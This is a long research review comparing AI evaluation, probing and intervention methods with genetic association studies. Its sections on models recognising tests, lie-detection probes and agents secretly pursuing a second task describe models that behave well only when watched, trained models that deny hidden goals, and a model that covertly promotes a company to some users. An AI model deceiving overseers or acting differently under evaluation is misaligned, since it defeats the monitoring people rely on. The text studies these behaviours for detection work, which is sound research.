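A model can behave quite differently when its set-up changes. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer a question about its own record with extended reasoning turned off, but answered it with reasoning on. A test result therefore describes a model together with its settings, and anyone predicting the model's behaviour in another set-up has to know what has changed and why it matters. Zhu's leaderboard partly addresses this by listing the same model separately at each reasoning-effort setting.

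Even small changes in a test's content can change its results. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted benchmark scores drastically. One of Blandfort and Pawar's fifteen methods was to write new scenarios like those in an evaluation and use the model's behaviour in them to predict its behaviour in the originals. It was the most expensive method in the study, and its average correlation was only 0.14, though it reached 0.56 for harmful acts by agents in staged conflicts. A tester therefore cannot assume that two scenarios that look alike to a person will have the same effect on a model.

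Even a large test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If its true rate of compliance is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000. The tester can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that, but if users send a million similar requests a day, the model could still comply with 300 of them.

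In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, rather than waiting for one to appear. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they tested more prompts, and they extended the trend to make forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method doesn't require knowing why the model produces harmful answers. It assumes that the untested prompts resemble the tested ones, so it may fail if users find a new kind of jailbreak.

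In Blandfort and Pawar's study, several of the newest models behaved in nearly the same way in every situation on the evaluations for agents, often because they hardly ever misbehaved. This left too little variation to predict, so Blandfort and Pawar compared new and old models on four simpler evaluations instead. A record of almost no misbehaviour is good news if it is genuine, but it gives little idea of which situations would make a model misbehave.

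### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well only when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. A language model could do something similar without anyone planning it, if its training led it to behave better in situations that look like tests.

Models can often tell evaluations from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. That model is now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably no worse at this.

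A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it, but Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their checks could not detect whether models did. The newest models' near-perfect records on the agent evaluations may therefore reflect good dispositions, or only good behaviour when they recognise a test.

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the test itself causes a distribution shift, which is unusual. Adding more questions of the same kind will not help, since the model can detect those too. GWAS do not have this problem, because a person's DNA stays the same whether or not a laboratory reads it. For this reason, behavioural tests of AI may be worse predictors than polygenic scores.

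### Behaviour as a subject in its own right

Most of these methods try to predict a score or a rate. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that researchers should study how AI agents behave, as biologists do with animals, and not only whether they succeed. If two negotiators get the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, someone who records only the discount will miss the difference. Similarly, two coding agents may both make a program pass its tests, one by fixing the error and the other by writing special cases for the test inputs.

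Cherep and colleagues state the problem formally. Let M(π) be the score of an agent π, and φ(π) a property of interest, such as its strategy. If two agents A and B have M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B), the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds another measure, taken from the record of what the agents do, that differs whenever the property does. For the coding agents, this measure could be the size and structure of their changes to the program.

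To be sure that a behavioural test always separates different strategies, a researcher would need another way of knowing what the strategies are. In practice, a test can separate the strategies somebody has thought of, which is still much better than giving a single score.

Cherep and colleagues also want tests that change an agent's surroundings. In earlier work, they and others intercepted the pages of an online shop and altered prices, ratings and other details before a shopping agent saw them. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all of these changes. Because this is an intervention, the result is a causal claim about what influences the agents' choices. A GWAS cannot provide that, so the third premise fails for tests of this kind, even though they reveal nothing about the computation inside the model.

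Behavioural science can be useful without replacing the study of mechanisms, because it answers other questions. The biologist Niko Tinbergen asked what produces an animal's behaviour in the body, what purpose it serves, how it develops and how it evolved. Only the first of these questions is about mechanism in the sense used here. Cherep and colleagues regard behavioural science and work on the insides of models as complementary. Someone who has traced a circuit may still find it hard to say how the model will act across many different environments, while a behavioural test can reveal a regularity whose mechanism others can trace.

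A regularity can be real, however, and still have a different explanation from the one its name suggests. In 2025 Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose into the range for high anxiety after it read an account of a traumatic event, then fell after a relaxation exercise. The input caused the change, so the experiment passes the interventionist test. But published writing contains many descriptions of how people feel after an ambush or a car accident, and of how they answer questionnaires, so GPT-4 may only have continued the text in the way its training made likely.

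Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, examined this rival explanation by showing the same texts to three models from other developers and asking what a person who had read them would score. All three predicted both the rise and the fall, including their approximate size. A researcher who had never tested GPT-4 could therefore have forecast the main results from what people have written about anxiety. GPT-4 may still have had a state resembling anxiety, but the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because such a state would have led to the same answers. The forecasts missed two results. In the original study, GPT-4's score had also fallen after a vacuum-cleaner manual, which Ben-Zion's team had used as a neutral text, but this fall did not reappear when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four newer models.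 In those runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation exercise than any forecast had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber treat Claude's larger fall as a reason to look inside that model, but they take neither result as evidence of anxiety.

Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this kind of extrapolation. Behavioural experiments can do better if nothing in the input describes the expected reaction. For example, a researcher could make an agent's tools fail whatever the agent does, without any text that mentions helplessness, and then see whether it still tries to use them once they work again.

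Even then, behaviour may not settle the matter. Dogs that had received electric shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades psychologists thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Another explanation was that passivity is the normal reaction to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Researchers distinguished between them by silencing a region at the front of rats' brains while the rats could end shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but the next day, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had any control. The first explanation could not account for this, because these rats had learned that their actions worked.

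## What probes show: information present and information used

Probes resemble GWAS more closely than most behavioural tests do, because a probe adds up many measurements to predict a trait and relies on association alone. Probes therefore best support the third premise of the argument from genetics, that the AI methods share the relevant features of GWAS. But probes can also pick up information that the model never uses, a weakness that GWAS lack. Researchers can remove much of the confounding in a probe by changing the texts they train it on, and geneticists can do nothing similar with people.

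### Training and scoring a linear probe

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, is a weighted sum. If a layer has d activations, a₁ to a_d, the probe's score is

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

The S-shaped function σ that Ruan and colleagues used for benchmark scores turns this score into an estimated probability p that the text has the property. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes separate activations for each, so researchers often average the score over all the tokens.

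To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and records the activations. A program then adjusts the weights and the constant b to minimise the total penalty over all the texts, leaving the model unchanged. The penalty for each text is −ln p if it has the property and −ln(1 − p) if it lacks it. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and b is −1. A prompt with activations 1.5 and 0.5 scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that it is harmful. The penalty is 0.20 if the prompt is harmful and 1.70 if it is not.

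The researcher then scores the probe on new texts. One way is to choose a threshold and count the correct answers, misses and false alarms. Another is to compute the AUROC, which needs no threshold because it measures only how well the probe ranks the texts.

Probes of this general kind are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones did about as well as asking a language model to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because Gemini computes its activations anyway. But probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A short harmful passage hardly changes the average score of a very long prompt, so one solution was to use the highest-scoring tokens instead.

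### A property that can be read but may not matter

An accurate probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations, though people often infer more from it. Suppose a user asks a model for 7 × 8 + 5, and a probe can read the number 56 from the activations before the model answers 61. The model may not use the 56 at all. It may use it in a minor way, such as to check the size of an answer it obtained by another route. Or it may compute the 56 first and then add 5 to it. In that last case, changing the stored 56 to 60 should make the model answer 65. If the number served only as a check, the change might occasionally upset the answer but would not reliably produce 65. The probe would be equally accurate in all these cases, because it provides evidence only at Pearl's level of association.

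A probe may also read something other than the property it is named after. In an invented set of 1,000 prompts, half are harmful, and a certain keyword appears in 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. A probe that reads only the keyword will flag 450 harmful prompts and pass 450 harmless ones, so it is 90% accurate. It will be about as accurate on new prompts from the same source, however many are tested. But if the keyword becomes equally common in both groups, say because journalists start to write about it, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. For example, if half of each group contains the keyword, the probe flags 250 harmful prompts and passes 250 harmless ones.

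The model may or may not rely on the keyword as the probe does. If it refuses exactly the prompts that contain the keyword, the probe will still predict refusals perfectly after the change, but it will detect harm no better than chance. If the model's refusals depend on a better measure of harm, the probe will fail to predict refusals as well as harm. The probe's original score of 90% doesn't show which kind of model it was tested on.

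### Control tasks and erasure

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Hewitt and Liang objected in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a probe's results, like a craftsperson's, depend on more than the materials. A powerful enough probe may learn a task by itself and rely little on the model.

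Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the control task, which replaces the real labels with random ones. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, each distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe that learns them has presumably memorised them. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

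Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more complex ones of similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure's assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. Activations usually identify the word, which is enough to look up its random label. The paper tested a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite.

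Selectivity can also be high when a probe detects only the keyword. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of models, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property. In the keyword example, the probe would get a high selectivity without detecting that property. If the 1,000 prompts get random labels, the keyword won't help predict them, so the probe will score about 50% on new prompts and its selectivity will be 90 − 50 = 40 points.

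Researchers now design controls for specific shortcuts that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves the success rate at each position unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone can't explain their success.

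Another safeguard is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with its random starting weights. If the probe does equally well on that copy, training didn't put the information in the activations. This can happen because even a random network passes on a good deal of information about its input. Researchers can also test a probe on shifted data, such as prompts in which the keyword is equally common in both groups, but they have to suspect the keyword first.

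None of these checks shows whether the model uses the information. For that, a researcher can erase it and see whether the behaviour changes, an approach that Yanai Elazar and colleagues called amnesic probing in 2021. In the simplest version, the researcher removes from the activations a whatever lies along the probe's weights w:

a′ = a − (w·a / w·w) w

Here w·a is the weighted sum without the constant. In the example with weights 2 and −1 and activations 1.5 and 0.5, w·a is 2.5 and w·w is 5, so the new activations are 0.5 and 1. Their weighted sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. It will be 0 for every other prompt too, so the probe now gives the same output for all prompts. The same information may remain in other combinations of activations, so the researcher trains a new probe on what is left and repeats this until no probe succeeds.

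If the behaviour stays the same after a thorough erasure, the model wasn't relying on the erased information. A change in behaviour is harder to interpret, because erasing "harmfulness" may also erase the keyword or damage the activations more generally. Removing an equal number of random directions gives a baseline for general damage, but it does not separate the effect of harmfulness from that of the keyword.

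### Darade and Thorat's arithmetic models

Researchers can more easily test whether a model uses a quantity when they know exactly which quantities to look for. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (May 2026) trained three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to convert numbers into other bases. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a position D. The model has to report the digit at position D when N is written in base B, counting from 0 at the right. The answer is the remainder when ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ is divided by B, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

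For example, if N = 300, B = 16 and D = 1, then Bᴰ = 16 and N/Bᴰ = 18.75, which rounds down to 18. Dividing 18 by 16 leaves a remainder of 2. The formula suggests that a model might work through the same steps. The models answered correctly 99.83% of the time for combinations of number and base they had not seen in training.

Darade and Thorat found all the steps with linear probes and measured how much of each quantity's variance the probes could explain. The probes explained 100% of the variance in Bᴰ at the first point measured and, a few layers later, 96% of the variance in N/Bᴰ, both before and after rounding. They worked best for these quantities at the token for D. For the final answer, they worked best near the end of the network, at the positions where the model writes its output, and explained 94% of the variance there. The quantities appeared in roughly the right order, which suggests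 but does not establish that the models follow the formula.

Two baselines weakened that conclusion. A weighted sum of the raw numbers N, B and D explained only 25% to 50% of the variance in the quantities, so the activations contained more than such a sum. But probes could also read much of this extra information from untrained copies of the networks, in some cases nearly as well as from the trained ones. For N/Bᴰ, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one.

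Darade and Thorat then blocked the route by which information passes from the D token to the output. Blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%, so the models rely on this route. Blocking only layers 4 to 9, counting from 0, left accuracy at 99.75%. Extending the block to layers 2 to 9 lowered accuracy to 91%, and extending it to layers 1 to 9 lowered it to 35%. The models therefore depend mostly on information that leaves the D token in very early layers, although the probes could still read N/Bᴰ at that token in much later layers.

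The decisive experiment replaced the information passing along this route with the information from a different prompt. In the example, N/Bᴰ is 18.75. If the output depended on receiving that quotient from the D token, substituting the information from a prompt with N = 100, where the quotient is 6.25, should change the answer. In the tests, substituting information from a prompt with a different N or a different B never changed the answer. With a different D, the models gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore take only D from the D token, even though that token also contains the quotient.

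The quotients might still have mattered elsewhere, so Darade and Thorat also searched for a circuit by keeping only those connections between positions that hurt performance when removed. About 28% of the possible connections remained, and with those alone the models were 93% accurate. The three circuits shared 17 of the 18 connections that appeared in any of them. N, B and D reached the output mostly by separate paths and combined only there.

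How they combine is still unknown. The models may compute a quotient at the output positions, so the experiments don't rule out the formula. They show that a probe can read a quantity with near-perfect accuracy, at a plausible place and time, even when the quantity plays no part in the computation a researcher would have guessed from it. Similarly, the autophagy program in Ota and colleagues' map of red blood cells tracked the cause of a trait but was not on the path from that cause to the trait.

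### Language models and brain recordings

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about language models and the brain. They use electrodes to record a person's brain activity while the person reads or listens to a story, run a language model on the same words, and fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to each electrode's signal. The sum often predicts the signal for new words better than chance. Some researchers infer that the model and the brain process language in similar ways.

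*Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) supports a version of this view. It scrambled word order and gave models extra training on the story to separate information about single words from information about how they combine. It attributes part of the match between models and brains to something beyond single-word information and next-word prediction. But much simpler features can also predict brain signals well. In one set of recordings, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found that a word's position in its sentence predicted the signals about 91% as well as GPT2-XL's activations did. Position also accounted for everything an untrained copy of GPT2-XL could predict. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) likewise identifies positional information as key to the match.

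Slow drift in brain signals is a further problem, because it makes neighbouring moments resemble each other whatever the words mean. If a researcher randomly assigns moments to training and testing, many test moments will have near-copies in the training data.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied much stricter tests to brain recordings of people watching films or listening to podcasts and stories. To count as aligned, a model's activations had to predict the signals better than several controls, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time so that they no longer matched the words. They also had to reproduce the pattern of responses across brain sites, lose predictive power selectively when Jia removed a particular kind of linguistic information, and come reasonably close to the level of agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 comparisons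 that combined these tests passed. The results would have suggested much more alignment under a looser standard, since 196 of 414 predictions improved on a simple baseline.

A test this strict might reject everything, so Jia checked that it could give a positive result. An artificial signal passed all the tests, and repeated recordings in one dataset matched each other across brain sites. But in the podcast recordings, different people's brains did not match each other well enough to pass, so a model's failure there means little. Also, few participants had complete data for every test. Jia's result is better evidence that earlier claims were premature than that language models and brains have nothing in common.

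In a second analysis, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), Jia judged prediction separately from the other tests. In two of the datasets, 67 of 432 comparisons still beat the matched controls. The eight models were small by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and their advantage was confined to particular cases. Their activations helped predict brain signals, but the evidence did not show that the models and brains share an organisation or computations. The test that removed linguistic information changed only the model's features, so showing that a brain uses that information would require an intervention on the brain.

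### Probes for lies and deception

Some probes are meant to detect when a model is lying. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one on simple facts that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and found that it transferred well to more realistic deception. They reported that it flagged at least 96% of deceptive replies and 1% of ordinary ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) identified a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging a reply. Correcting it lowered the 96% to 73.2%.

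Probes can be almost perfect at detecting the kind of deception they were built for. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each of ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies, and nine had an AUROC of at least 0.993. A standard probe like Goldowsky-Dill's averaged 0.689 on the same datasets. Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer accounted for 2.7%. A probe whose results depend so heavily on a few words in its training prompts is probably detecting something narrower than deception.

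*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports a similar drop in four larger models. The probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on new types. Adding more training examples kept improving the probes on the original type but made them slightly worse on new ones. This is a worse result than in GWAS, where adding more Europeans did little to improve predictions for people of African ancestry.

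Lies that a model learns in training may also differ from lies that a prompt requests. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model believed that the user was female and used feminine verb forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Two kinds of probe had median balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81 on prompted lies, but 0.52 and 0.65 on trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.50.

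Other experiments suggest that models often still represent the truth in these new settings, but the probes use the wrong parts of the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play and tested it on three other kinds of deception, where its AUROC ranged from 0.606 to 0.874. Probes trained directly on those kinds, using the same model's activations, reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the information was there. A probe trained only on role-play could recover most of it if the researchers restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 well-chosen combinations of activations, but they needed examples from the new settings to choose those combinations.

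It is sometimes clear what the probes learn instead. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography that perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. This is weaker evidence of a general signal for lying than it looks, because all the lies came from the same prompt template, and the paper concedes that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts systematically. They asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says in its ordinary role. Most existing probes did well at first, but the instruction to play a character always accompanied the false answers, so a probe could succeed by reading the instruction. The researchers then placed true and false answers after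 the same instruction. In another test, they set truth against obedience. One prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's reply is either "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, or "[11]", which obeys it but is wrong. The table shows the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Instruction differs | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
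| Goldowsky-Dill's, trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Cooney's, which reads the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| A probe based on paired true and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score far below 0.5 means a probe ranks answers in nearly the reverse of the right order. On the last test, the older probes mostly scored obedient answers as true. To avoid this, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the prompt orders the model to give wrong answers, so that the obedient answer is false. The new probe's perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 is better evidence, because it was not trained on the characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. On a newer model, Cooney's probe passed the test of obedience but scored 0.171 when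 true and false answers followed the same instruction.

A shortcut can even make a model appear to have lost the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the true number and the number the model should report are always the same, so the training data cannot settle which of the two the probe reads. On conversations with rivals, where the two numbers are opposites, one such probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. Another probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations. It also had more examples, and it may only have read a stored copy of the prompt. Even so, its score shows that the first probe's failure did not mean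 the truth had disappeared.

The best results so far come from training on many kinds of falsehood at once. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes that combine activations from several layers. On two tests in which an AI agent secretly pursues a second task, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly ahead of the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. Performance kept improving with more data, up to the full dataset. Goyal and colleagues had found that extra data hurt performance, but their extra examples were all of one type of lie, so variety probably matters more than quantity.

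Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models that had learned to deny their hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. On five of the models, the AUROC for separating false denials from honest ones was between 0.904 and 0.997. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was a lie for one and true for the other, so the text alone could not distinguish them. These results are a large improvement on those from Cooney and colleagues' probes. However, a much simpler method, asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", did about as well across the eight models.

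The probes also depend on what is active in the model at the time. One of the eight models promoted a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Perhaps the model does not represent itself as having the goal in conversations with free users. An auditor who tests the model only as a free user would still miss the goal.

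Better prediction hasn't brought much explanation. One of the best probes in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study is a small transformer, which is harder to interpret than a weighted sum. Yoo and Skapars tried to describe in words what their useful combinations of activations represent, but they acknowledge that they have not removed those combinations to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

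### Confounding in probes and in GWAS

The keyword works like a DNA variant that has no effect on height but usually accompanies one that does. Both predict well until the association fails. A prompt template resembles ancestry because it affects a whole example and can make many unrelated features look informative at once. Jayabahu's allies are the extreme case, like two variants that everyone in a study inherits together.

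Unlike geneticists, AI researchers can create the missing combinations themselves, by writing a conversation with a rival or a prompt in which the correct answer breaks the rules. Thinking of a confounder is harder than writing the examples that remove it. Von Klinski and colleagues added one new kind of training example, which removed a confounder that had affected nearly every earlier probe.

However, removing confounding establishes more in genetics than in probing. If a variant still predicts height when geneticists compare siblings, something in that stretch of DNA very probably affects height, though the effect may be tiny and its mechanism unknown. A model computes its activations from the input, and some may be by-products with no influence on the answer, so even a probe free of confounding can decode information that the model doesn't use. Darade and Thorat's probes decoded N/Bᴰ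 without relying on a keyword or template, yet only D from that position affected the output.

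## What interventions on models add

Researchers can experiment on AI models far more freely than geneticists can on people. This is the strongest objection to the argument from genetics, since GWAS yielded so few mechanisms partly because experimenting was difficult. Experiments on models have already revealed mechanisms that no GWAS could have, but mostly in very small models or for one prediction at a time. Researchers also disagree about what a model's basic parts are, a problem geneticists largely don't have.

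### Experimental access to people and to models

The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes several advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains, which are also advantages over genetics. Researchers can record how every neuron in an artificial network responds to millions of inputs, without noise or neuron fatigue. If they forget to record something, they can run exactly the same network again. They also know the strength of every connection.

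| | Human genetics | A model whose weights are available |
|---|---|---|
| Access to every part | the whole genome, but little of what living tissue does with it | every weight and every activation |
| Exact repetition | none, since each person lives once | the same input and settings give the same run |
| Freedom to change parts | wide in cells and animals, very narrow in people | any weight or activation |
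| Cost of one test | laboratory work lasting days or weeks | one run of the model |
| Natural units | genes, mostly agreed | disputed |

Geneticists have learned more about mechanism by silencing thousands of genes one at a time in cultured cells. But traits such as height and educational attainment can't be measured in cultured cells, so geneticists still have to infer how a change in a cell would affect a person. A researcher who changes an activation in a model can observe the effect on the model's behaviour directly.

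Even so, researchers cannot test everything. Checking each component of a model takes one run per component, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so researchers often use a faster approximation to pick candidates and run the full test only on those. A small model with 46,080 components needs 46,080 short runs, which is feasible, but testing every pair of components would take more than a billion. Outsiders cannot run any of these tests on the leading commercial models because the developers do not release the weights.

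Genetics has the advantage in the last row of the table. Biologists mostly agree on where each gene begins and ends, and nearly everyone has the same set of genes, so two laboratories that silence the same gene are doing the same thing. In a model, the unit could be a neuron, a group of neurons, a whole layer, or a pattern of activity spread over thousands of neurons. Researchers can change any of these without knowing whether it is one part of the mechanism, only a piece of one part, or pieces of many parts.

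### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution and leaves the rest of the model running. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it, at least on that input. The experimenter has to replace the component's output with something, usually zero, its average, or its value on another input, and none of these is a natural "off" setting.

Activation patching is more precise because it replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Paris" and "Rome". The outcome is the difference between the two words' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The numbers in the following experiment are invented.

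1. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations. The score for "Paris" is 4 higher than the score for "Rome", which makes "Paris" about 55 times as probable.
2. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt. The difference is now −3, in favour of "Rome".
3. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again. At one layer, at the last token of the landmark's name, the saved Eiffel Tower activations replace the model's own. The later layers then compute as usual, and the difference comes out at 2.6.

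*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses a formula for the share of the answer that a patch restores:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The "clean" run is the one that gives the wanted answer, here the Eiffel Tower run, and the other is the "corrupted" run. The patch restores (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8, or 80% of the difference between the two runs. The model now scores "Paris" higher, although the prompt asks about the Colosseum. Repeating the third step for other layers and tokens shows where the information about the landmark is and when the model uses it.

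A probe could have shown that the landmark is readable at that point, but the patch also shows that later layers respond to the activations there. Like a GWAS, though, patching cannot detect the effect of anything that does not vary. Both prompts have a city as the answer, so whatever makes the model answer with a city will have the same activations in both runs, and swapping them will change nothing.

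Patching also works in the other direction, by inserting activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, patching from clean to corrupted finds what restores a behaviour, while patching from corrupted to clean finds what breaks it. The results can differ. If a behaviour needs two components, breaking either one will destroy it, but restoring only one will not bring it back.

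Patching has had some large effects on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. With one example in the prompt, the model followed the ABA rule 17% of the time. The researchers then took activations from a ten-example prompt and inserted them at three groups of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Accuracy rose to 88%, compared with 99% when the prompt itself contained ten examples. Patching only the last group, which retrieves the answer, gave 67%, so the improvement did not come only from copying a finished answer into the run.

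Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction, usually the difference between two averages. Suppose μ₁ is the average of a layer's activations over many prompts with plural subjects, and μ₀ is the average over prompts with singular ones. The researcher replaces the activations h with

h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

where α sets the strength. If there are only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for plural and (1, 2) for singular, the difference is (2, −1). With α = 1.5, a prompt whose activations are (1, 1) gets (4, −0.5) instead, and the model should become more likely to choose a plural verb.

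Steering can be nearly as strong as patching. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reduced the probability of correct answers to 0.014 by steering with directions calculated from the answer words. Patching in activations from a different answer reduced it to zero. The same steering method can also use directions calculated from instructions such as "Answer with joy". This may be enough for a developer who only wants a more cheerful model, but controlling a behaviour through steering explains little about how the model produces it without steering.

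### How few components decide a prediction

Patching and ablation become more informative when researchers use them to find a whole circuit. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted how many components determine a single predicted token. The main test used a model with the same design as the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve layers and, by Oskin's count, 46,080 components. Each component adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running total, scaled by how active the component is, so we can calculate how much each one directly raises or lowers the predicted token's score.

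The number of components behind a prediction depends heavily on whether opposing contributions are allowed to cancel. Suppose three components add 5, 3 and 1 to a token's score, while a thousand others each add or subtract 0.1, in equal numbers. The small contributions cancel, so the three large components supply the whole net total of 9. If we ignore the signs, the total is 109, and it takes 894 components to reach 90% of it. On real predictions, Oskin's median was 53 components when contributions could cancel and 23,971 when they could not.

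Ablation suggests that the smaller count is more useful. Removing enough of the components with the largest contributions usually changed the prediction, while removing equally many at random changed it at most 5% of the time. The smallest set of top contributors whose removal changed the prediction had a median of 13 components, although no such set existed for 27% of predictions.

Oskin then searched for sets of components that could produce the token by themselves. The search kept a few components at the position where the model makes its prediction, set all the others there to zero, and checked whether the model still chose the same token. If it did not, the search added components that fed into the ones already kept. At the end, it removed every component that was not needed. The search succeeded for 115 of 150 predictions, with a median of eight components. Eight random components never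 reproduced the token, and the eight with the largest contributions did so for only 7% of predictions. Oskin excluded the 12% of cases in which the model gave the right token with no components kept.

Twelve models trained by other people gave similar results. The table shows Oskin's own model and four of the twelve.

| Model | Components carrying 90% of the score | Smallest removal that changes the token | Smallest sufficient set found | Successful searches | Share of the model the prediction draws on |
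|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's own | 53 | 13 | 8 | 115 of 150 | 1.6% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 81 | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 101 | 7 | 6 | 60 of 150 | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 191 | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 | 1.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 330 | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 | 1.9% |

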